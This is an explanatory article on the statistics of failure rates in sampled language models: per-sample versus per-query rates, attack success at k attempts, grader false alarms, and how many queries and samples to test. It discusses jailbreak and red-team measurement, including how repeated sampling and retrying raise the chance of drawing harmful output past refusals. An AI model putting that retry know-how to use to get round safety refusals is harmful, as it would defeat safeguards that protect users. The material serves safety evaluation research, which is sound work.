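# Per-query and per-sample failure rates of generative models that sample their outputs

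## What a failure rate counts when outputs are random

A generative model produces text, images or other content in response to an input. Most such models, including the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, choose their output partly at random, so one input can lead to many outputs. If a small fraction of those outputs is harmful or wrong, the model can answer the same question safely a thousand times and fail on the next try.

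When outputs are random, a model's "failure rate" can mean the share of outputs that fail, the share of inputs that count as failing, or the chance that at least one of several attempts at the same input fails. For a single model, these figures can differ by a factor of hundreds. The gap matters most for systems in heavy use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put a typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

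### How a language model draws an output

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The software then draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws an end marker.

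The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* works through one such step for the opening "So long and thanks for", using a vocabulary of only four words. The scores for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. "All" is the most likely next word, but more than half of the draws give a different one. Each drawn token also becomes part of the context for the next, so an answer that opens with "Sure" will usually continue very differently from one that opens with "I can't".

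The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probability of failure on a given input is the sum of these output probabilities over every output that counts as a failure. Nobody can list all of those outputs, so testers draw samples and count the failures.

Temperature is the number by which every score is divided before the softmax step. At temperature 1, the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5, in the same example, "all" rises to 0.59 and "that" drops to 0.02, and at 0.1 "all" reaches 0.95. A temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, and the result is greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

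A model's failure rate depends on the sampling temperature, and the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures. The models complied least often, in 3.0% of responses, at temperature 1.0, the highest tested. Larsen suggests that text at that setting is less coherent and more often fails to engage with the request, which would lower the compliance rate without making the models meaningfully safer.

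### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

Even with greedy decoding, which removes the intended randomness, real servers often return different text for the same query. Anthropic has warned in its developer documentation that even at temperature 0.0 "the results will not be fully deterministic".

Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced the main cause in September 2025. Their explanation starts with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds a huge number of terms to produce each token.

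The calculation for a query can change for reasons unrelated to the query, because a server handles many people's requests in one batch. The size of the batch depends on traffic, and the fast numerical routines split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. Many engineers had instead blamed parallel hardware, on the theory that processor cores finish, and so add their terms, in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects this explanation for language models in normal use, since the same set of requests, processed together, gives the same result each time. Changes in batch size usually have no visible effect. But when the two top tokens have nearly equal scores, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, a difference in the last digit can swap them, and the texts differ from that point on.

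To measure the effect, Thinking Machines ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a large Qwen model and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 completions gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the company rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 completions were identical. The deterministic routines were slower, though. In a separate test on a smaller model, the faster of two deterministic versions took 42 seconds for a job that the standard software finished in 26.

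The number format can also change a model's greedy output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy outputs on a set of mathematics problems across different system configurations. Over 90% of the examples diverged somewhere with BF16, a common 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that switching between two 16-bit formats can change the output even on identical hardware.

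A change in a response's wording doesn't necessarily change its label. Larsen ran each harmful prompt five times at temperature 0, and the label (refusal, partial answer or compliance) changed at least once for 5 to 12% of the prompts, depending on the model. Some of these changes came from the model that assigned the labels, which alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 changes for one of the four models tested.

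Evaluators can't test some recent systems at temperature zero through the providers' interfaces, so they have to deal with random outputs. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page, customers must set that model's temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset. Anthropic tells developers to omit the temperature setting for Claude Fable 5.2.

### Queries, samples, failures and graders

A *query* is one input to the model with its full context, such as earlier turns of the conversation and any standing instructions. It is drawn from a stated distribution, which is part of the definition because a model's failure rate on a benchmark of harmful requests is a different quantity from its failure rate on ordinary traffic.

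A *sample* is one output drawn at random from the model for a given query. A *failure* is a sample that breaks a stated criterion, and the *grader* is the person, rule or model that decides whether it does. A sample or test is *clean* if the grader found no failure in it.

Measured failure rates also depend on the grader, which can make mistakes. Two grading models in Larsen's study agreed on 89.1% of the responses they both labelled. For one tested model, the share of prompts whose label changed at least once across 20 responses was 32% with one grader and 27.3% with the other. Small grading errors matter more when each query is sampled many times. If a grader wrongly flags one clean output in 10,000, independently each time, it will flag about 63% of perfectly safe queries at least once over 10,000 samples per query.

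Every rate is based on the *per-query failure probability*, p(x), which is the chance that one sample for the fixed query x is a failure. Jones and colleagues call it the "elicitation probability". A single sample either fails or doesn't, but p(x) can take any value from 0 to 1, and much of what follows depends on how p(x) varies across queries. The value of p(x) also depends on what is held fixed during sampling. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat the attacker's wording, the model's response and the grader's verdict as random, and draw all three again on each attempt. In their setting x is a harmful goal, and p(x) averages over the many prompts that an attacker might write for it.

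### Three rates and two models

The *per-sample failure rate*, μ, is the average of p(x) over queries:

μ = E[p(x)]

It is the chance that a random query, sampled once, yields a failure.

The *failure-prone share*, q(τ), is the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds a threshold τ:

q(τ) = P(p(x) > τ)

Jones and colleagues call the same thing "behavior frequency", and they use a threshold so that a query counts only if it routinely produces the behaviour.

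The *at-least-one rate*, R(k), is the chance that a random query, sampled k times independently, yields at least one failure. One sample is clean with probability 1 − p(x), and k independent samples are all clean with probability (1 − p(x))^k. Subtracting from one and averaging over queries gives

R(k) = E[1 − (1 − p(x))^k]

When k = 1, this equals μ. As k grows, it rises towards the share of queries that have any chance of failing.

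Two hypothetical models show how much the rates can differ. Model A fails with probability p(x) = 0.001 on every query. Model B always fails on one query in 1,000 and never fails on the rest. Both have a mean failure rate of μ = 0.001, so a test that draws one sample from each of many random queries cannot distinguish them.

When each query is sampled 1,000 times, the share of queries that fail at least once, R(1000), is 1 − 0.999^1000 = 63.2% for model A and 0.1% for model B. Extra samples don't raise model B's rate because it always fails on the same 0.1% of queries and never fails on the rest.

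Putting μ straight into the formula gives 1 − (1 − μ)^k, the chance of at least one failure when someone draws k *different* random queries and samples each once. For 1,000 queries, this is 63.2% for both models. Jones and colleagues call the chance of any failure across n queries, with one sample from each, the "aggregate risk". It is easy to mistakenly use the same calculation for 1,000 samples of a single random query, where 63.2% is right for A but 632 times too high for B. A description of a test as "a thousand attempts" is therefore incomplete unless it states whether the query changes between attempts.

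### "Per-query failure rate" needs a rule

People often report the share of queries on which a model fails. This share is well defined for model B, because each query either always fails or never does. For model A, it could take almost any value, depending on the rule for counting a query as a failure.

| A query counts as failing if... | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| its greedy output fails | probably 0% | 0.1% |
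| most of its samples fail | 0% | 0.1% |
| p(x) is above 0.0005 | 100% | 0.1% |
| p(x) is above 0.01 | 0% | 0.1% |
| at least one of 10 samples fails | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| at least one of 1,000 samples fails | 63.2% | 0.1% |

The first row includes "probably" because p(x) doesn't determine whether the greedy output fails. Greedy decoding produces one particular text, and any one long text may have a tiny probability under random sampling, so the greedy output could belong to the 0.1% that fails, though probably not often.

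Majority vote is close to q(0.5) when the grader gives only two verdicts and the tester draws many samples. It is meant to measure what a model usually does with a query, so it leaves out rare failures. The at-least-one rule can catch rare failures, but its result depends on the number of samples. Two laboratories that correctly applied it to model A with 10 and 1,000 samples would publish figures about 60 times apart.

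Real models show the same pattern. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open-weight models 313 plainly worded harmful queries. They took one greedy output per query, then 10,000 samples per query at temperature 1.0. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy output on 1.6% of the queries (about five) and at least one harmful sample on 74.0%. The corresponding figures were 1.6% and 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.3% and 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

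The comparison changes both the temperature and the number of samples, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sampling more. Grading errors might also explain some of the rise, but probably not most of it in the Llama case, because the same grader flagged only 17.9% of the same queries for Olmo. It therefore can't raise many false alarms unless they depend heavily on which model wrote the text.

### Which rate answers which question

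If nothing distinguishes a person's single question from the rest of the traffic, their risk of a failure is μ, which is one in 1,000 for either hypothetical model. For someone who knows exactly what they will ask, p(x) for that query is more useful. With model B, it is either 0 or 1.

An operator who counts incidents also needs μ. With one output per query, the expected number of failures in N queries is N × μ, however the risk is spread across queries. At a million queries a day, both models would produce about 1,000 failures. An expected count is easy to confuse with a probability. A footnote in Angell and colleagues considers a million daily queries with a failure probability of one in a million, and treats the chance of at least one harmful output as roughly 1. The expected number of harmful outputs is 1, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%.

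An operator can prevent all of Model B's failures by finding and blocking the small set of queries that cause them, but Model A has no such set to block. q(τ) is useful here because it measures how much of the input space needs repair, with τ set to the risk the operator is willing to accept. A similar problem arises with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random.

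Their remedy is a consistency score. They run each task several times, calculate its success rate p̂, and average (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks. The score is 1 when every task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when every task succeeds half the time. It works well for agents that fail often, but it barely separates the two imaginary models, whose failures are rare. Model B would score 1 and model A 0.996. Distinguishing them requires a measure based on the failures themselves.

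R(k) is the relevant rate when an attacker can retry. When the queries are harmful goals and the samples are an attacker's attempts, R(k) is called the *attack success rate at k attempts*. If 1,000 attackers each bring one random goal and try it 1,000 times, about 632 succeed against model A and about one succeeds against model B. This comparison assumes that each attacker sticks to one goal. Against model B, an attacker who would accept any harmful output does better by changing the query than by repeating it, and once the attacker finds a query that produces harmful output, it does so every time.

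Any such figure should come with the number of attempts, k, and a definition of an attempt, which could be a new sample for the same prompt, a reworded prompt, or a new conversation. Reporting k matters because, as Feng and colleagues observed, the ranking of two attack methods can change as k grows.

Testers can't observe these rates directly, so a careful report gives a *certified bound*, which is an upper confidence limit on a failure rate, computed from test data at a stated confidence level. The simplest case is the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the rate is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence, so 3,000 trials without a failure support a bound of 0.001. To bound μ, each trial must draw a new query and sample one output for it. If all 3,000 samples come from a single query, they bound only p(x) for that query.

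## The chance of at least one failure in k attempts

A tester can measure the at-least-one rate, R(k), by sampling each query k times and counting the queries with at least one failure. The method comes from code generation, where the rare event is a success and one working program out of many is enough. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) credit a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues with the measure, called pass@k, which is the share of programming problems for which at least one of k generated programs passes the tests. Replacing "passes" with "fails" turns pass@k into R(k).

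### Estimating the rate from stored samples

Direct counting gives noisy results because it reduces k samples to a single yes or no for each query. Chen and colleagues drew more samples than they needed (200 per problem, for values of k up to 100) and used all of them. Suppose that c of a query's n samples fail. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n samples, and C(n − c, k) of these choices contain only clean samples. The share of choices with at least one failure is therefore

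1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The average of this figure over all queries is an estimate of R(k).

For example, a tester might draw 10 samples for a query, find one failure, and want to know the chance of at least one failure in five attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five samples from 10, and 126 of them leave out the failure, so the estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.50.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning it gives the right answer on average over many repetitions of the test. A given set of k independent samples is clean with probability (1 − p(x))^k. The fraction in the formula is the share of all such sets that are clean, so its expected value is also (1 − p(x))^k.

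Using the observed failure rate, c/n, as p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average. In the example, it gives 1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41, which is the true value if p(x) is 0.1, so this method may look better than the unbiased estimator. But a tester who samples such a query 10 times will see no failures about 35% of the time, and will sometimes see two or more. Averaged over all possible results, this method gives 0.35, while the unbiased estimator gives 0.41. The average is too low because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p grows, so guessing p(x) too high raises the result by less than guessing it too low reduces it. Chen and colleagues found that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k.

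The same counts also give the average position of the first failure when the stored samples are put in random order. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates it as (n + 1)/(c + 1), which is 5.5 in the example.

The estimator requires k to be no larger than n, because it depends on choosing k samples from the n collected. No other formula based on n samples can be unbiased when k is larger than n, because its expected value is a polynomial in p(x) of degree at most n, and the target has degree k. Small samples also barely distinguish between small probabilities. A query with a p(x) of 0.01 has a 90% chance of producing ten clean samples, and a query with a p(x) of 0.00001 has a 99.99% chance. Over 1,000 attempts, the first query is almost certain to fail at least once, while the second has only a 1% chance of failing.

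To estimate R(k) for k greater than n, testers have to assume something about how p(x) varies across queries. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that it follows a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and has a shape set by two parameters. They fit the distribution to the observed counts and calculate R(k) from it. For large k, the result depends mostly on the shape of the distribution near zero, where a small sample gives the least information. According to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, the shape near zero also determines whether the average success rate follows a power law in k.

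### Succeeding every time

For some systems, one success among several attempts isn't enough. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested AI agents as customer service workers for an online shop and an airline. A language model played the customer, and the agent had to leave the company's database in the one correct final state. The paper introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k independent trials of a task succeed, averaged over tasks.

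If an unsuccessful trial counts as a failure, then all k trials succeed exactly when none of them fails:

pass^k = E[(1 − p(x))^k] = 1 − R(k)

For a task with s successes in n trials, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as C(s, k)/C(n, k). Since s = n − c, this estimate equals 1 minus the estimate of R(k).

The names pass@k and pass^k are easy to confuse, but pass@k rises with k and pass^k falls. In the shop tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single trials, so its μ was about 39%. Its pass^8 was about 25%, so its R(8) was about 75%.

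More recent agents are also inconsistent. In *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-step tasks in realistic software products, the top-ranked model, Kimi-K3, succeeded at least once in three trials on 87.62% of tasks and in all three on 58.82%. It therefore succeeded in some trials and failed in others on about 29% of tasks. Repeating an unchanged task measures only this kind of inconsistency, so *ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines pass^k with tests in which the task is altered or the agent's tools fail.

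### What the average failure rate implies

Many tests measure only μ, the failure rate for one sample per query. Even without knowing how p(x) varies, a tester can use μ to put limits on R(k):

μ ≤ R(k) ≤ 1 − (1 − μ)^k ≤ kμ

The first inequality holds because k attempts include a first attempt, which fails with probability μ. The last holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances.

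The middle inequality holds because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises. For example, two queries with failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, each sampled twice, have a 0.19 and 0.51 chance of at least one failure, which average 0.35. If both queries had the average probability of 0.2, the chance would be 0.36. Differences between queries lower the result because more of the failures are repeats on the same query, which don't count again. The general rule is Jensen's inequality. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to a similar quantity, the chance that a group of attempts contains both a success and a failure. Variation around a fixed average can only reduce that chance too.

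The two hypothetical models from the previous section are the extreme cases. Model A fails with the same small probability on every query, so its chance of at least one failure in k attempts equals the upper limit, 1 − (1 − μ)^k. Model B always fails on a few queries and never on the rest, so its chance stays at the lower limit, μ, however large k becomes.

The limits can be far apart. If μ is 0.0001 and k is 1,000, R(k) lies between 0.01% and 9.5%. The simpler upper limit, kμ, gives 10%. A tester usually has only a certified upper bound on μ. For instance, a test of 30,000 random queries with no failures supports a bound of 0.0001 at 95% confidence. Then only the upper limit on R(k) applies, so R(1000) is at most 9.5% and could be zero. At 100,000 attempts the upper limit is more than 99.99%, so the bound on μ barely constrains R(k).

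Measured rates usually fall between the extremes. For GPT-4o on the shop tasks, μ was 39%, so R(8) could have been anywhere from 39% to 98%, and the measured value was about 75%. Chen and colleagues' code-writing model, Codex, solved 28.8% of problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. If every problem had been equally hard, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them. The Codex comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues recommend a different temperature for each k.

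Two settings can have the same μ and very different values of R(k). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, gave 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling settings and collected 49 responses per prompt in each setting. A response counted as a success if the model complied. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20% in all but the highest-temperature settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and many of those succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

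Chouldechova and colleagues object to comparing a rate for one attempt with a rate for many. They criticise a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%, because the first method had 392 responses per prompt and the second had one. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses.

Sampling a single random query k times can give the same chance of at least one failure as sampling k different random queries once each, but never a higher one.

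### Limits on the share of failure-prone queries

The average rate also limits q(τ), the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds τ. Each of these queries contributes more than τ to the average, so together they contribute at least τ × q(τ), and this can't exceed μ. Therefore

q(τ) ≤ μ/τ

Markov's inequality limits the share of queries that can have high failure rates. If the mean failure rate across queries, μ, is 0.0001, at most 1% of queries can fail more than 1% of the time, and at most 0.02% can fail more than half the time.

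The same reasoning works in other directions. This table shows what each rate implies for the other two.

| Known rate | Limits on μ | Limits on q(τ) | Limits on R(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ | – | at most μ/τ | from μ to 1 − (1 − μ)^k |
| q(τ) = q | from τq to q + τ(1 − q) | – | at least q × (1 − (1 − τ)^k) |
| R(k) = R | from 1 − (1 − R)^(1/k) to R | at most R / (1 − (1 − τ)^k) | – |

A low R(k) at a large k is strong evidence that nearly all queries have a low failure probability per attempt. If R(1000) is 1%, then at most about 1.05% of queries can have a failure probability above 0.003, because each such query has more than a 95% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts.

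A high R(k), by contrast, only loosely constrains the average rate. Angell and colleagues measured an R(k) of 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B over 10,000 samples per query, and that figure alone is compatible with any μ from about 0.013% to 74%. To predict the number of harmful outputs, an operator would need the underlying failure counts.

### How grader errors accumulate

A grader's mistakes build up over repeated attempts just as real failures do. If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of clean outputs, and its errors are independent, it will flag 63% of harmless queries at least once in 1,000 attempts. To keep that share below 1%, it could wrongly flag only about one clean output in 100,000. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take about 300,000 clean outputs with no false alarms.

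If a grader has an average false alarm rate of 0.1%, the share of harmless queries it flags at least once in 1,000 attempts can be anything from 0.1% to 63%. The share is lower when the false alarms are concentrated on a few queries, for example because the grader wrongly flags one type of harmless question every time.

Failures that the grader misses usually matter less as k grows. Suppose a query fails 1% of the time and the grader overlooks half of those failures at random. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of catching at least one is still above 99%. But more attempts don't help catch a kind of failure that the grader always overlooks.

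Nguyen, Menon and colleagues showed in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) how much the choice of grader matters. They sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times, with the same wording and at a temperature of 0.8, and counted a request as successful if at least one of its 100 answers passed the grader.

| How the answers were graded | Requests with at least one success |
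|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| A classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| A language model scoring refusal, specificity and persuasiveness | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | about 42% |

The first method failed because an answer can avoid phrases such as "I cannot" without being helpful. Some answers were incoherent text containing words from the request. Nguyen and colleagues hadn't validated the language-model grader independently, so the 50% is uncertain too, though the informal reading broadly agreed with it.

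Even 42% is a large increase from the 0% that the same model scored under all three automatic methods with one answer per request. The two results are consistent. Even if the 50 requests were a random sample, 50 answers without a failure would show only that μ is below about 6% at 95% confidence, so R(100) could still be more than 99%.

Human checks provide mixed evidence on how often false alarms distort results based on many attempts. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for more than 6,000 outputs that an automatic grader had flagged as harmful. On one small model, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*,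 had two people check 400 flagged outputs and found that false alarms often affected repeated sampling less than a single greedy output. Most successful runs with repeated sampling contained several harmful outputs, so one grading mistake rarely changed the result.

The findings are compatible if the real failure rates differed. When a query fails much more often than the grader errs, most flags are correct and the query usually gets several. When real failures are as rare as grading errors or rarer, a single flag is weak evidence of a real failure.

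Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged outputs per query instead of stopping at the first. If each flag has a 30% chance of being correct, independently of the others, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five flags is correct. Having people read the flagged outputs is more reliable and often practical. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a harmless query produces only about one flag per 1,000 attempts.

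### Counting only consistent failures

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (May 2026) proposed a stricter measure, Consistency for Attack Success, which counts an attack prompt as successful only if all k evaluations return a verdict of "harmful". If p is the chance of a harmful verdict in one evaluation, the expected score is E[p^k].

Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the measured success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 tested combinations of attack, model and grader, though the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. The drop disappeared when the grader's temperature was set to 0. The experiment therefore measured how consistently the grader judged the outputs, and gives little evidence about how consistently the models produced harmful ones. At temperature 0 the grader's verdicts don't change at random, but they can still be wrong, and each new output is another chance for a mistake.

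The measure suits researchers who want a collection of attack prompts that work reliably. As a safety measure, it would miss rare failures. The chance that model A fails 10 times in a row is 10^−30, so its score would be practically zero even though its R(1000) is 63%. Model B would score 0.1% on both this measure and R(1000).

E[p^k], the chance that all k attempts fail, also differs from pass^k for a model's safe behaviour, which is the chance that all k attempts are safe. Queries with mixed results count towards R(k) but not towards either of these.

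### Repeats that are not separate attempts

The formulas for R(k) assume that the attempts are independent. If a system is deterministic, sending it the same query 1,000 times gives the same result every time, so R(1000) equals the failure rate of a single attempt.

Zhang and colleagues found this fault in their own experiment, where one test condition sent an identical prompt 100 times to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The answers varied only through small numerical effects of batching, so the 100 draws were in effect one attempt repeated. They raised the temperature to 1.0 and reran the whole set of experiments.

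As a check, they recommend counting the distinct responses to each query, dividing by the number of draws, and taking the median over queries. In their corrected experiments the figure was between 0.97 and 1.00. For the 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman that Thinking Machines generated at temperature 0, it would be 0.08. A low figure needs a closer look but doesn't prove that the draws are dependent, because a safety filter that blocks every attempt may return the same refusal each time. A high figure doesn't prove independence either, since responses can differ in wording and still share the opening that determines whether they fail.

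Attempts can also depend on each other because the person making them learns. An attacker who uses each refusal to revise the next prompt doesn't have a fixed chance of success per attempt, and Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from their method. To measure R(k) for this attacker, a tester has to run the full sequence of k attempts on each query and count the queries on which the model fails at least once. The tester can't reshuffle the stored attempts to get a better estimate, because each prompt after the first was written in response to earlier refusals.

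## How many queries to test and how many samples to draw from each

A tester who can sample 10,000 outputs could send 10,000 different queries once each, or 500 queries 20 times each. The choice affects how precisely the test measures μ, the average failure rate per sample, and what the tester can conclude if nothing fails. Below, N is the number of queries and m is the number of samples from each.

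### How repeated samples affect precision

The usual estimate of μ is the number of failures divided by the total number of samples, Nm. Chance can make it too high or too low, both because the tester may pick unusually risky or safe queries and because the samples from a given query may fail at a rate above or below its p(x).

Consider the share of one random query's m samples that fail. Its variance is

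Var(p(x)) + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/m

Var(p(x)) measures how much the failure rate p(x) varies between queries, and drawing more samples per query doesn't reduce it. E[p(x)(1 − p(x))] measures the chance variation between samples from the same query, which averages out as the number of samples per query, m, grows. Averaging over N independent queries divides both terms by N.

When m = 1, the two parts add up to μ(1 − μ), the variance of any yes-or-no outcome with probability μ. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of this total that comes from differences between queries:

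ρ = Var(p(x)) / (μ(1 − μ))

Substituting ρ into the earlier expression gives the variance of the estimated μ:

μ(1 − μ)/(Nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor μ(1 − μ)/(Nm) is the variance if each of the Nm samples came from a different query. The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, which measures how much sampling the same query repeatedly inflates the variance. Each sample shares its query with m − 1 others, and each of those adds ρ to the design effect. Dividing Nm by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of queries, sampled once each, that would give an equally precise estimate.

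Model A, which fails 0.1% of the time on every query, has a ρ of 0 and a design effect of 1, so 20 samples from each of 500 queries are as informative as one sample from each of 10,000 queries. Model B, which always fails on 0.1% of queries, has a ρ of 1, so the same 10,000 samples are only as informative as 500 independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, and the 10,000 samples are equivalent to about 950 independent ones. Drawing more samples from the same 500 queries would barely help, because each query can provide the equivalent of at most 1/ρ independent samples, which limits the total to 1,000.

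If one sample from a random query fails, the chance that another sample from that query also fails is μ + ρ(1 − μ), which is close to ρ when failures are rare. A tester who has sampled many queries once each can therefore estimate ρ with few extra samples by resampling only the queries that failed.

### Measured correlations

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, even unlimited runs of each problem would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%.

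Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) measured lower correlations for ten models that answered mathematics problems four times each at a temperature of 1. The four models that solved 1 to 6% of the problems had a low ρ, from 0.03 to 0.14, but so did one model that solved 43% (0.10). Rare events don't always have a low ρ, and model B is a counterexample.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals in their answers, ran each prompt 20 times. Its 2,400 outputs provided only as much information as about 407 independent ones. Repeated grading has the same problem. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated the same items ten times, and the ten ratings provided less information than two independent ones. Asking the same grader again is therefore a poor way to correct its mistakes.

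| Repeated task | Repeats per item | ρ | Independent results they are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a programming problem (Zhou and colleagues, 14 comparable models) | 5 | 0.59–0.95 | 1.0–1.5 |
| Solving a mathematics problem (Kulkarni and colleagues) | 4 | 0.03–0.67 | 1.3–3.7 |
| Answering a prompt that may lead the model to name someone (*Who Gets Named*) | 20 | 0.26 | 3.4 |
| Rating an item (*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error*) | 10 | 0.50–0.93 | 1.1–1.8 |

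None of these studies measured harmful outputs, so a safety tester shouldn't simply borrow a value from the table. ρ also depends on sampling settings, and it approaches 1 as temperature approaches zero because a query's outputs vary less. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, ran 225 short scenarios 30 times each at temperature 0, and the answers hardly changed between runs. Counting all 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard error (the square root of the estimate's variance) about 5.5 times too small, roughly the square root of 30.

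### Choosing the number of samples per query

If adding queries takes no extra effort, one sample per query is the best way to estimate μ. For a fixed total of Nm samples, how the tester divides them affects the variance of the estimate only through the design effect, which is smallest when m = 1.

Repeating prompts can reduce the standard error much less than adding new ones. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) drew 50 answers from Llama 3.1 8B for each of 541 instruction-following prompts. The model scored 71.1%, with a standard error of 1.51 percentage points. By the formula above, one answer per prompt would have given a standard error of about 1.95 points. Drawing the same total of 27,050 answers from different prompts, one each, would have given about 0.28 points.

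New queries often do cost something. An expert may have to write a realistic request, or an engineer may have to build an environment for an AI agent. Let r be the cost of preparing a query, measured in samples. Testing one query then costs r + m, and its contribution to the variance is proportional to ρ + (1 − ρ)/m. For a fixed budget, the best m minimises the product of the two. Multiplying them out leaves two terms that depend on m: mρ, which grows with m, and r(1 − ρ)/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the standard formula for two-stage surveys:

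best m = √(r × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

Rounded to a whole number of samples, with a minimum of one, the best choices are:

| Cost of a new query | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as one sample | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 samples | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 samples | 44 | 10 | 3 |

With Zhou and colleagues' figures for the programming problems, two samples per problem are better than one only when a problem costs more than about seven times as much as generating a program. They put the threshold at about 3.5 times, where the formula's value for m passes 1, but m has to be a whole number. Five samples, the number they used, would be best when a problem costs about 88 times as much as a program.

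The number of runs per problem doesn't need to be exactly optimal. If each problem really cost ten times as much as assumed, using five runs would make the confidence interval only 1.3% wider than under the best design. If each cost a tenth as much, the interval would be 9% wider.

A tester may want some repeated samples to measure ρ, even when they don't improve precision. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, which estimated ρ to within about 0.1 on average in their data. If failures are rare, a small pilot may contain none, and then it can't be used to estimate ρ. Repeated samples also help find the queries that sometimes fail, and a tester can draw extra samples from suspicious ones as results come in.

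### Error bars from the data

A tester who has some failures can calculate error bars without estimating ρ, by working out each query's failure rate and basing the standard error on how much those rates differ. This is a clustered standard error, with each query as a cluster. Evan Miller's 2024 paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals* set out the method for language model evaluations and gave advice on resampling. Miller also calculated how large a test needs to be. According to *GYROval*, a tester typically needs about 1,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points.

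Clustered errors can change a test's conclusions. In the programming study, the usual interval for 495 pooled runs per model was about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With corrected intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

The method doesn't work if no sample fails. Every query then has an observed failure rate of 0, so the standard error is also 0, even though the true failure rate may be higher.

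### What a clean test proves

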